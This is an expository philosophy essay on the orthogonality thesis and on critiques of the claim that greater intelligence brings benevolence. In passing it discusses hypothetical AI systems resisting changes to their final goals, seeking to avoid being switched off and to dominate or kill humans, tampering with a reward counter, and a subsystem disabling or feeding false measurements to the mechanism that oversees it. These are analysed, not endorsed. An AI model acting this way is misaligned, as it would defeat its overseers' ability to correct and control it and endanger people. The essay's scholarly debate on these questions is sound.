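# The orthogonality thesis of Bostrom and Armstrong as an answer to the claim that intelligence brings benevolence

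## The claim that intelligence brings goodness, and the thesis that denies it

The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can, in principle, go together with nearly any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong (2013) then defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes stand at right angles and a point can move along one without moving along the other. Both men wrote about artificial agents, especially superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

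The orthogonality thesis denies what many people expect, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then act on it. If they were correct, making a machine clever enough would also make it good. Armstrong admits that some philosophers will find the thesis too obvious to need defending, but he defends it because he finds the opposite view "surprisingly common".

### Who expects intelligence to bring goodness

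The most fully argued case comes from András Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-like ability across virtually all domains.) Kornai builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to derive morality from the bare fact of acting for a purpose. In Kornai's summary the argument runs roughly like this, with each agent speaking for itself:

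1. I do something voluntarily, for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own definition of "good".
3. I cannot act at all without freedom and well-being, so for me these are necessary goods.
4. I therefore have a right to them.
5. Other agents who act for purposes have a right to theirs.
6. So every such agent has this right.

Gewirth calls the result the principle of generic consistency, which requires agents to act in accord with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. The argument is attractive because it starts without a moral premise. It depends heavily on the move from step 4 to step 5, where a claim that I make for myself becomes one that I must grant to everybody. An amoralist would stop at step 4, and Gewirth takes particular care to rule this out.

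Kornai wants to turn this into a formally verified proof, so that an AGI could no more escape morality than square the circle with ruler and compass. He admits that everything depends on the proof. If it succeeds, it will "trump" the orthogonality thesis, but only for machines able to follow it. Philosophers are far from agreed that it will succeed, and he quotes one, Nielsen, who thinks Gewirth's central thesis "just has to be wrong". He also concedes that an AGI might fail to recognise humans as purposive agents, much as people fail to recognise animals, and that contradicting oneself is a fairly mild pain which people put up with all the time.

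That last concession seems the most damaging. A machine can override somebody's freedom however sound the argument against doing so, whereas no machine can square the circle, whether or not it accepts the proof that this is impossible. Even a flawless version of Gewirth's proof would show only what a consistent agent is committed to, not what a given agent will do. Kornai has not given up on the idea. In his slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations* (2025), he suggests that language models could easily become agents who set their own goals, and that by declaring themselves such agents they would submit to Gewirth's principle.

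Mark Waser reached a similar conclusion in 2008 by a different argument. As Armstrong reports it, Waser's view is that certain moralities are attractors, so an AI that starts out under some mild constraints will drift towards those moralities. The underlying idea is that minds that have to live together tend to end up behaving ethically and cooperatively. Because this view depends on the initial constraints, it does not derive goodness from intelligence alone.

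Armstrong calls the general position Convergence, the claim that "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals", where "small" means smaller than the present range of human motivations. Convergence alone does not imply that these goals are good, so the hopeful view requires that further claim.

Ordinary people seem to share the hope, at least in Britain. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mainly British, and registered each study's plan in advance. In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, which experts had rated extremely high or very low on intelligence. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how moral they expected the agent to be. They expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, both for the man and for the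 AI. In another study, a sudden breakthrough raised the agent's intelligence from very low to superhuman. Participants' ratings of its morality also rose, more for the AI than for the man.

People might have taken "moral" to mean only "knows the rules", which a cleverer machine plausibly would, so Myers and Everett separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence covered understanding norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes and explaining one's judgements. Motivation covered caring about harm, helpfulness and fairness. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. People still expected a more intelligent agent to care more. In a study of 362 people, the boost in intelligence raised perceived moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for the man. In the last study, 365 people judged directly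 how much the boost would change the agent's other traits. For the AI, they expected a rise in moral competence (1.25 standard deviations) and a somewhat smaller rise in moral motivation (0.92).

Participants generally trusted the AI more when it was described as more intelligent. They saw it as more dangerous in some studies, less dangerous in others, and equally dangerous in the rest. These results come from short written descriptions of imaginary agents, and Myers and Everett are clear that a popular belief about the thesis is not evidence for or against it. The finding about motivation is still striking, because the definition of intelligence that participants had just read gave them no reason to expect it.

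### How the thesis came about

Bostrom had separated moral insight from motive nine years before he named the thesis. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he granted that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. But its designers would still choose its original motivations. They might choose service to humanity, or something as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible, and a machine built to make paperclips would resist every attempt to change that goal.

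In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman (2010) considered three ways greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might find that treating people well serves its own goals, have lasting benevolent dispositions, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that each is either insufficient or unlikely to occur unless designers deliberately build for it.

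Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, heard Fox present the case and summarised it in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). Fox argued that kindness out of self-interest depends on other people's power to monitor, reward and punish, and that humans may have no such power over a superintelligence. Fox illustrated this with how humans treat horses. Kindness could instead be built into a machine's goals, but Fox argued that a simple goal could lead the machine to use up things that people value, while most complicated goals would require arrangements of the world's atoms in which people could not live. Cannon thought horses were a poor example, given the growing influence of the animal rights movement, but he agreed that engineers should not count on benevolence arising by itself.

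### What the thesis claims

The two later papers made the argument more general by carefully defining a few terms. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues only because it helps to reach a final goal. Most people who file a tax return, for example, do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they care about. The thesis is about final goals only.

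"Intelligence" also has a narrow meaning here. Bostrom uses it for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental intelligence for short. Critics reply that human-like general intelligence includes judging one's own goals. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better word and keeps "intelligence" only because everybody uses it. By his informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

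Bostrom's thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." In other words, "more or less any level of intelligence" could accompany "more or less any final goal". His examples include an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi for ever. The thesis is related to David Hume's doctrine that belief alone cannot move anyone to act, though Bostrom does not base it on Hume.

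The thesis is about what is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects human beings, may still be hard in practice, even for somebody who already knows how to build the intelligence. The thesis also assigns no probabilities, so it is not a forecast that intelligent machines will have bad goals. Armstrong expects the first real AIs to come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to those teams that high intelligence will not supply good goals and that they have to put the goals in themselves.

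### The exceptions

"More or less" is there because some combinations do fail. Bostrom mentions three constraints, which he describes as weak:

- A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex goals, since these take a lot of memory.
- An agent only really has a goal if the goal is connected to the way it makes decisions, and that takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence.
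- A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and he narrows it to a version he can defend. He first removes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient might start at any level of intelligence, but it would not stay at that level, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent in the first place. Another example uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement that the system cannot prove. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. That statement changes whenever the agent becomes more intelligent.

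He also excludes goals that are too complex to use. If describing the goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is, the agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. He keeps impossible goals, because an agent can have a goal and work with it without being able to achieve it. For example, an agent can want to disprove a basic rule of logic, even though it will never succeed.

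Armstrong narrows the thesis most by leaving out how agents change over time. He argues only that certain agents can exist, and does not try to show that an agent could change its goals while its intelligence stayed fixed, or the reverse. Because any agent can be made less intelligent, the interesting part of his claim concerns highly intelligent ones: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are "of feasible complexity" and do not intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence.

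Armstrong says that his arguments make this restricted thesis more likely, but don't prove it, for agents that humans could actually build. For these agents he defends a weaker version, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have", with the same two provisos. He thinks this version keeps nearly all the practical importance of the strong thesis. That seems right, because a designer who hopes that intelligence will make an agent ethical needs it to constrain the agent's goals a great deal.

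### Would an agent keep its goals?

Even if a highly intelligent machine with bad goals can exist, a machine that starts out with a bad goal might see its mistake and reform as it grows more intelligent. The standard reply is goal stability, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent deciding whether to change its final goal can judge the change only by the goal it has now. An agent that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, and that is nearly always the goal it already has. The philosopher Leonard Dung concludes in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgement.

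An agent usually has reason to keep its final goals, but Bostrom describes four situations in which it might change them on purpose. If others can see its goals, it may adopt ones that make it more trustworthy, such as keeping its promises for their own sake. It may have reason to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about what it wants. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or storing part of a goal may take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth, in which case the agent drops it. Humans change their final goals more easily. Bostrom's example is people who do not particularly care for children now but decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake later.

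James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström build on the case of visible goals in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). A utility function scores outcomes, and here it stands for the agent's final goals. They point out that "can freely vary" is ambiguous. It could mean that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, which is the strong reading, or only that each pairing is possible in some environment, which is the weak one. They accept the weak thesis and offer counterexamples to the strong one.

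One of these is a game between an AGI and a woman called Alice, who can play Nice or Mean. The AGI promises her a reward for playing Nice. It would rather she play Nice and be paid than play Mean and get nothing, but once she has played Nice, it gains nothing by paying. Alice expects it not to pay and plays Mean, so both do worse than if she had played Nice and been paid. The AGI can avoid this by rewriting its utility function so that breaking its promise greatly lowers its utility, and by showing Alice the change. The change serves the AGI's old goals but leaves it with different ones. Whether an AGI chooses to make such changes generally depends on how intelligent it is, so Miller and colleagues count cases like this against the strong thesis. They grant that one could equally count them as exceptions to goal stability.

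This is weaker support for the claim that intelligence brings goodness than it may seem. The AGI adopts whatever goals make others treat it better. These include keeping promises, but also a real desire for revenge even when revenge harms the AGI itself, because that desire makes its threats believable. The pressure to adopt such goals also depends on how powerful the others are. Miller and colleagues expect AGIs in fierce competition with their equals to give up almost all of their original goals. But they say the full thesis holds for an AGI far more powerful than anyone around it, and that is the AGI whose goodness humans would most need to rely on.

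### Are the constraints really weak?

Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, objects to Bostrom's description of the constraints as weak. He argues that if a simple agent cannot hold a complex goal, then innumerable goals are beyond any given agent's reach. He also generalizes the example of a mind that wants to be stupid. Any purpose that directly or indirectly undermines the agent who has it will stop that agent from continuing as it is, and there are innumerable such purposes too.

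Cannon is right that the excluded combinations are innumerable, but the limit on complexity excludes fewer of them as intelligence grows, so it matters least for the very intelligent agents that the dispute is about. The limit on self-undermining goals does apply to those agents, but it restricts how long an agent lasts with such a goal and leaves open whether it could have the goal. This limit would help the case for benevolence only if goals harmful to people also tended to be self-undermining. Cannon hints at this in an earlier post when he asks whether a machine could succeed at winning wars or making money if it destroyed the setting that makes such pursuits possible. Perhaps it could not, but then an intelligent machine has reason to preserve whatever its goal depends on, and making paperclips depends much more on metal and energy than on people.

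Bostrom dropped the word "weak" when he reworked the passage for his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Cannon welcomed the change but insisted that the qualifications, strictly speaking, still defeat the thesis. He then granted that the final goals of possible intelligences can vary much more than experience with humans and animals would suggest, which is most of what the thesis's defenders want. His remaining objection, to the words "freely vary", is fair, but Armstrong had already left them out of his version.

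## Bostrom's argument from what intelligence and motivation are

Bostrom argues for the thesis mainly from what intelligence and motivation are, and he starts by warning against trusting intuition about other minds. The brains of the political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had the same layers and types of neuron, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, however different the two people may seem. Human minds occupy only a small part of that range, so human motives are a poor guide to what other minds would want. An intelligent alien might well care about food, injury or its offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

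This removes a reason to expect human-like motives in a machine, but it doesn't show that intelligence can go with almost any goal. For that, Bostrom relies on the idea that planning is a search for the best means, which can serve any end. For example, a route planner does the same calculations for an ambulance driver as for a bank robber. If intelligence is skill at this kind of search, being more intelligent does not determine what the search is for.

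*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes this separation. Classical decision theory simply assumes it, by treating what an agent knows and what it values as independent variables. In living things, however, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good explanation of why animal intelligence comes with animal values, but it less clearly applies to machines, which did not evolve that way. Even if every learner needs some values in order to learn, those values need not be good.

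### What if beliefs can motivate?

Besides planning better, more intelligent agents tend to have more accurate beliefs, perhaps including moral ones. But on Hume's theory of motivation, moral beliefs alone would not move them to act, because a belief leads to action only together with a desire. The belief that an umbrella keeps off rain makes people pick one up only if they want to stay dry, and the belief that cruelty is wrong would likewise restrain only those who want to avoid doing wrong.

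Many philosophers think Hume was mistaken, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if he was:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override anything that its beliefs move it to do.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Somebody might build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, but is still very good at reaching whatever goal it has.

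The philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, finds all three unsatisfying. He points out that Bostrom never formally defends the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, but only answers objections to it. If moral beliefs motivate at all, Danaher expects them to do so very strongly, because believing that an act is wrong gives a decisive reason not to do it. He also thinks that skill at choosing means must include skill at forming accurate beliefs. Bostrom says the alien system would help his case if someone could build it to pursue any given final goal, but Danaher objects that this merely restates the thesis.

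He is right about the alien system. The reply about overriding desires seems better than he allows, because a decisive reason is not the same as a decisive motive. Many people sincerely believe they ought to stop eating meat but keep eating it. Bostrom needs only the possibility of an agent whose other desires are always stronger.

Danaher was milder when he returned to the subject in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). He compares the reply about missing beliefs to an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who holds that natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive, and that false beliefs might sometimes do this as well as true ones. An agent might likewise get what it wants without having true beliefs about everything. Danaher notes that many people reject Plantinga's argument, and that human designers would presumably want their AI to believe true things. But Bostrom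 claims only that high intelligence doesn't guarantee true beliefs in the areas people might like, and Danaher finds this harder to defeat. A paperclip maker needs to be right about steel and electricity, but it is much less obvious that it needs to be right about whether paperclips are worth making. Danaher still has some sympathy for the view that moral beliefs motivate, but given the uncertainty and the stakes, he advises people to proceed "as if" the thesis were true.

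### Is it unintelligent to ignore pain on Tuesdays?

Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, hold that certain preferences are irrational in themselves. Parfit's example is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anybody would.

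Bostrom takes no side on that. He says only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could be superb at prediction and planning while lacking some sensitivity to reasons that full rationality requires. The thesis is about intelligence rather than rationality because Bostrom wants to know what different systems would do, and a system that fails a philosopher's test of rationality could still have great power over the world.

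Bostrom treats moral facts the same way. Even if objective moral facts exist and fully understanding them necessarily moves an agent to act on them, he argues, an agent could be flawless at choosing means and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand those facts fully.

Danaher calls Bostrom's reply to Parfit a "dubious definitional game". He suspects that Parfit's example works, if at all, because somebody very good at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to his own future Tuesdays. But better prediction seems unlikely to add anything, since Parfit's man already knows on Sunday that he will be screaming on Tuesday, and he doesn't care. His plans would be terrible if he wanted as little pain as possible over his whole life, but he doesn't have that goal.

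Danaher has a point about planning, though, because the man's preferences change when Tuesday arrives. He will book a painful operation for Tuesday and then pay to cancel it on the day. Anyone who plans well would notice that he keeps undoing his own plans. Bostrom's sand-counting machine has no such conflict, so it illustrates his point better.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The worry about definitions comes back in a more worked-out form in Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. (This is Michael Cannon, not the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon.) They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction as follows:

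1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. To escape human control, a machine needs general intelligence, something like the human kind but more of it, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence.

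Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't repair the argument, whichever meaning is chosen. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Somebody brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of rethinking its goals.

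If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first is hard to defend. Existing programs play Go far better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to consider more than the game. It might realise, for example, that it would win more often if it had more computing power and nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that can widen its view as the general does is well on the way to general intelligence, and they ask why it would stop before questioning whether its goal was any good.

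They illustrate this with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved version of the Go-playing system AlphaGo. People who worry about extinction assume that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and could realise that it can't win while switched off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too. The same people supposedly assume that other thoughts are closed to it, such as these:

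- Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- World domination may involve suffering and the violation of rights.
- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
- Stabbing a human hurts them, and so the machine should avoid it.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.

Müller and Cannon see no good reason to draw the line there.

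Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't refute the thesis as Bostrom defined it, as they acknowledge. But if the objection succeeded, the thesis would be true only of machines too narrow to pose the kind of threat he had in mind. Müller and Cannon do not rule out serious damage from capable instrumental AI that people design or use badly.

### By what standard would a machine judge its goal?

Müller and Cannon list four things a defender of the thesis might say about a generally intelligent machine: it could not reflect on its goals, it could but wouldn't, it would reflect but never revise them, or it would revise them but not act on the new ones. Olle Häggström, one of Miller's co-authors on the counterexamples to the strong thesis, considers all four in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) and immediately rejects two. He argues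 that a machine that could not reflect on its goals would not, by definition, be superintelligent, and that a machine cannot adopt a goal without acting on it, since an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Bostrom is unsure whether a superintelligence would often reflect on its final goals. Humans seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a more intelligent machine would do it even more, but this could also depend on how people design the machine.

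Bostrom's main argument is that a superintelligence would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already has. If something prompts a paperclip-making superintelligence to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it can compare the two only by the number of paperclips each would produce. Bostrom is again relying on goal stability, this time to answer the claim that reflection would improve a machine's goals.

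The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a machine could not rise above its narrow view and use some more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had maximising paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He does allow that the machine might change its goal as part of a bargain. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy the machine and every paperclip it could find, but offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return for a change of goal, the machine would agree because more paperclips would then exist.

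Häggström answers the list of thoughts by separating two senses in which a thought might be open to a machine. The machine might be able to consider whether a proposition is true, or it might also be able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything that humans can, including that the moon is made of green cheese. It won't conclude that this is true, and greater intelligence makes it less likely to. So if the Go machine never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, that may be because the proposition is false in the machine's terms. If "utility" means games won, then killing everybody while winning the same number of games has a utility of exactly zero.

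That deals with the items that mention utility, but several of the others mix a fact with a judgement about what to do. The machine could easily work out that stabbing people hurts them, or that world domination would cause suffering. It would probably also agree that consistent goals are better, since inconsistent ones waste effort. Müller and Cannon are right that the line between their two groups of thoughts is arbitrary, but a defender of the thesis can draw it elsewhere, between knowing that something hurts people and caring that it does.

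### What Häggström concedes

Häggström himself raises the problem that defining "utility" in terms of the machine's own goal seems to assume that there is no objective standard of value. Giving "utility" some other fixed meaning doesn't help much, because a Go machine might understand that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and still not care about them.

An objective morality that motivates any mind intelligent enough to discover it would support the claim that intelligence brings benevolence. Häggström says this requires moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, and also that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn those facts and that learning them compels it to act on them. He calls these requirements together the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

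He concedes that if the package is true, most of his reasoning about paperclips fails, and the machine can be expected to give up its goal. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have paperclips as a stable final goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks it reduces the risk from AI without removing it. Even if the Tall Order were true, it might not save people. If the objectively right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence might replace humans with matter arranged to feel more pleasure per kilogram.

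### Would moral truth move a machine?

Dung takes up the same package as a direct objection to the thesis, crediting it to an earlier paper by Häggström. The argument has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. (This is a strong form of moral internalism. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary.)

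It seems to follow that a superintelligence would necessarily have some motivation to act morally.

These are respectable views. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 65.35% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. On motivation, 41.18% favoured internalism and 44.80% externalism. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, which Dung says plays only a minor role in current debates. PhilPeople's *Moral motivation* gives the results for philosophers of all kinds as 41.0% for internalism and 39.3% for externalism. Among departments comparable with those in the 2009 survey, internalism fell from 34.9% to 29.6% and externalism rose from 29.8% to 33.2%.

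The objection needs both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are clearly more likely to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker version, in which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or in which other motives can outweigh the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and its wish for paperclips might be much stronger than its wish to do right.

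Dung grants strong internalism, so his case doesn't depend on any of this. He argues that people have misunderstood what it implies. His example is the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory very well and is completely unmoved by it. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who gives other people excellent moral advice. Strong internalists usually allow that such people could exist, but deny that they sincerely judge that they ought to do anything. On one account, amoralists say "wrong" as if in inverted commas, meaning only what other people call wrong, and on another they lack the concept of wrongness.

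Either way, a lack of motivation disqualifies the amoralist, and more intelligence would not supply that motivation. The same applies to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for such a machine and implies only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting". His distinction also helps answer Müller and Cannon, because a superintelligence might be better than any human at working out what it ought to do and still have no motive to do it.

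Some defenders of the realist objection try to avoid this kind of reply by claiming less. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online forum post, argues against Armstrong's claim that intelligence constrains goals very little, but concludes only that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. The author reasons that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral facts, they will tend to have true moral beliefs. The author adds that believing something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it, so these agents' final goals will probably fit their moral beliefs. The author admits that a committed externalist can reject the step from belief to motive. One commenter objected that these are all tendencies, possibly weak ones, and that together they don't show that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

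Dung's point about amoralists raises a further problem for this argument, because "moral belief" can mean two things. If it means being able to tell right from wrong, intelligence may well bring it, but it need not motivate. If it means a judgement that necessarily motivates, intelligence alone may not bring it. The argument needs a single meaning that works in both steps. Müller and Cannon make much the same demand of the argument for existential risk.

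The forum post offers two ways to connect belief and motive. One is that an ideally rational agent who judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to make it a final goal. That may be true, but it concerns rationality in Parfit's demanding sense, which Bostrom's agents need not have. The other is that a sufficiently rational agent would feel some motivation from such a judgment, though other motives could outweigh it. The author accepts that this does not guarantee moral behaviour.

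A realist could still insist that the clever amoral machine is missing something real. If there are moral facts, failing to grasp them looks like an intellectual failing, and a superintelligence is supposed to have few of those. Perhaps fully understanding that suffering is bad requires having suffered, and nobody who has suffered can be wholly indifferent to it. Dung's reply shows that internalism by itself won't make a superintelligence moral, but it doesn't rule out a further premise like this about what moral understanding involves. The realist would have to argue for that premise and also show that a machine without this understanding could not become dangerously capable. That seems difficult. To predict how people will resist it, for example, a machine has to know what they believe is wrong, but it doesn't have to agree with them.

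*Against Coercion* (2026) revives the hopeful view. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share them, and an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow them whether or not its designers want it to. But it also stresses that moral laws differ from physical ones because moral agents can break them. An AI that is a moral agent might therefore know exactly what moral laws require and still do something else.

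## Armstrong's argument from how such agents could be built

Armstrong sets aside the dispute about moral truth because philosophers disagree even about what moral realism means, and no experiment can currently settle the matter. He treats the question of which motivations people could put into a machine as mainly empirical. He also hopes that looking at machines will help the philosophers. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to fail to fire because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. His reasons were also partly tactical. When he posted a draft online in 2012, he told a commenter that philosophers get defensive as soon as anyone mentions moral realism.

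Armstrong starts with agents that could exist in theory, moves on to machines about as capable as people, and ends with superintelligences that people might build.

### Agents that could exist in theory

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, an idealised agent that receives observations and a numerical reward and tries to collect as much reward as possible. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2<sup>−n</sup>. It then picks the action with the highest weighted average reward across those programs. Nothing in this procedure depends on what the reward is for. Somebody could tie the reward to paperclips made or to hungry people fed, and AIXI would plan equally well. No computer can run AIXI, and even the versions that a computer could run in principle need impractical amounts of computing power.

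In his draft, Armstrong wrote that AIXI works with any utility function. A commenter corrected him: AIXI maximises only what arrives through its reward channel and has no goals about the world beyond that. If its reward came from a paperclip counter, it would do just as well by tampering with the counter as by making paperclips. Armstrong accepted the correction, and in the published paper he writes about reward signals instead. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry edited by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, makes the same point about a computable version of AIXI. It adds that the thesis requires only one suitable agent among all possible designs. AIXI shows that one way of planning can serve any reward, but not that an agent can want paperclips.

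Armstrong then asks whether a highly intelligent agent with some arbitrary goal, G, could exist in our universe. He imagines a designer with AIXI's unlimited resources and the goal G, who sets out to design a physically possible AI that will achieve G. If the designer succeeds, then such an AI can exist. It doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because the design is not. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that for some goal G:

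- No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G.
- A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to produce one.
- A human society that badly wanted to build one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
- A human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do so.
- No training and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent that pursues G.

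Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he also says that the later ones all follow from the first and merely illustrate how strong it is. The list therefore adds no separate support, because anyone who accepts the first claim has already accepted the rest. Such a person will say that even an unlimited designer would fail, because no such design exists.

Armstrong's claims about human societies are not all equally convincing. In a footnote, he suggests that a society might want to build the algorithm because a powerful being has threatened to destroy everyone if they fail. The threat is a plausible reason to build the algorithm, since designers need not share the goal of the thing they design. It is less convincing for a society that pursues G itself, because people who make paperclips to avoid destruction want to survive and make paperclips only as a means to that. One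 of his proposals for machines has the same problem.

### Machines about as capable as people

Some designs satisfy the thesis by construction. If programmers give a machine an explicit utility function and a general procedure for maximising it, they can replace the function without changing the procedure. Armstrong doesn't rely on such designs, because many kinds of agent, including neural networks and humans, have no separate part that holds their goals.

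Armstrong argues from the variety of human motives. If people can build an AI, they can presumably build one with the goals of any person who has ever lived, most directly by copying that person's brain into a computer. His examples include religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and "instinctive accountants". Designers could then push these goals further, for instance by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, they could take a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe".

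A commenter on the draft objected that some serial killers hate their compulsion, so they don't really want to kill for its own sake. The reply was that the argument needs only some examples. That seems right, because a single clever person with cruel final goals is enough to show that human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. But human motives all come from similar brains with a shared evolutionary history, and without the speculative surgery they don't include anything like a final goal of making paperclips.

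Armstrong then tries to turn instrumental goals into final ones, since people's instrumental goals are far more varied than their final goals. Someone who holds a gun to your head can make you do almost anything without changing how intelligent you are. Armstrong proposes putting the gunman and the victim into one machine. The gunman can be a simple program that measures progress towards the goal G and punishes or erases the rest of the machine if progress is poor. The rest of the machine has to be as capable as a person and care most about its own survival. In another version, the machine works like a company, with an internal reward in place of an employee's wages.

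The machine as a whole passes Armstrong's informal test for having G as a goal, since it works towards G from almost any starting point for as long as the threat holds. But the part that does the thinking has survival as its only final goal, and it makes paperclips only because it is threatened. If it found a way to disable the gunman, or to feed the gunman false measurements, it would have no reason to make another paperclip. The more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to find such a way, so the design is least reliable for the highly intelligent agents that the thesis is about.

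Armstrong suggests that a human-like victim would soon adopt the gunman's goals as its own, as some hostages do, and that the machine would then no longer need the gunman. That would make G a genuine final goal. But the suggestion relies on a quirk of human psychology, and Armstrong says elsewhere that the victim need not be anything like a human.

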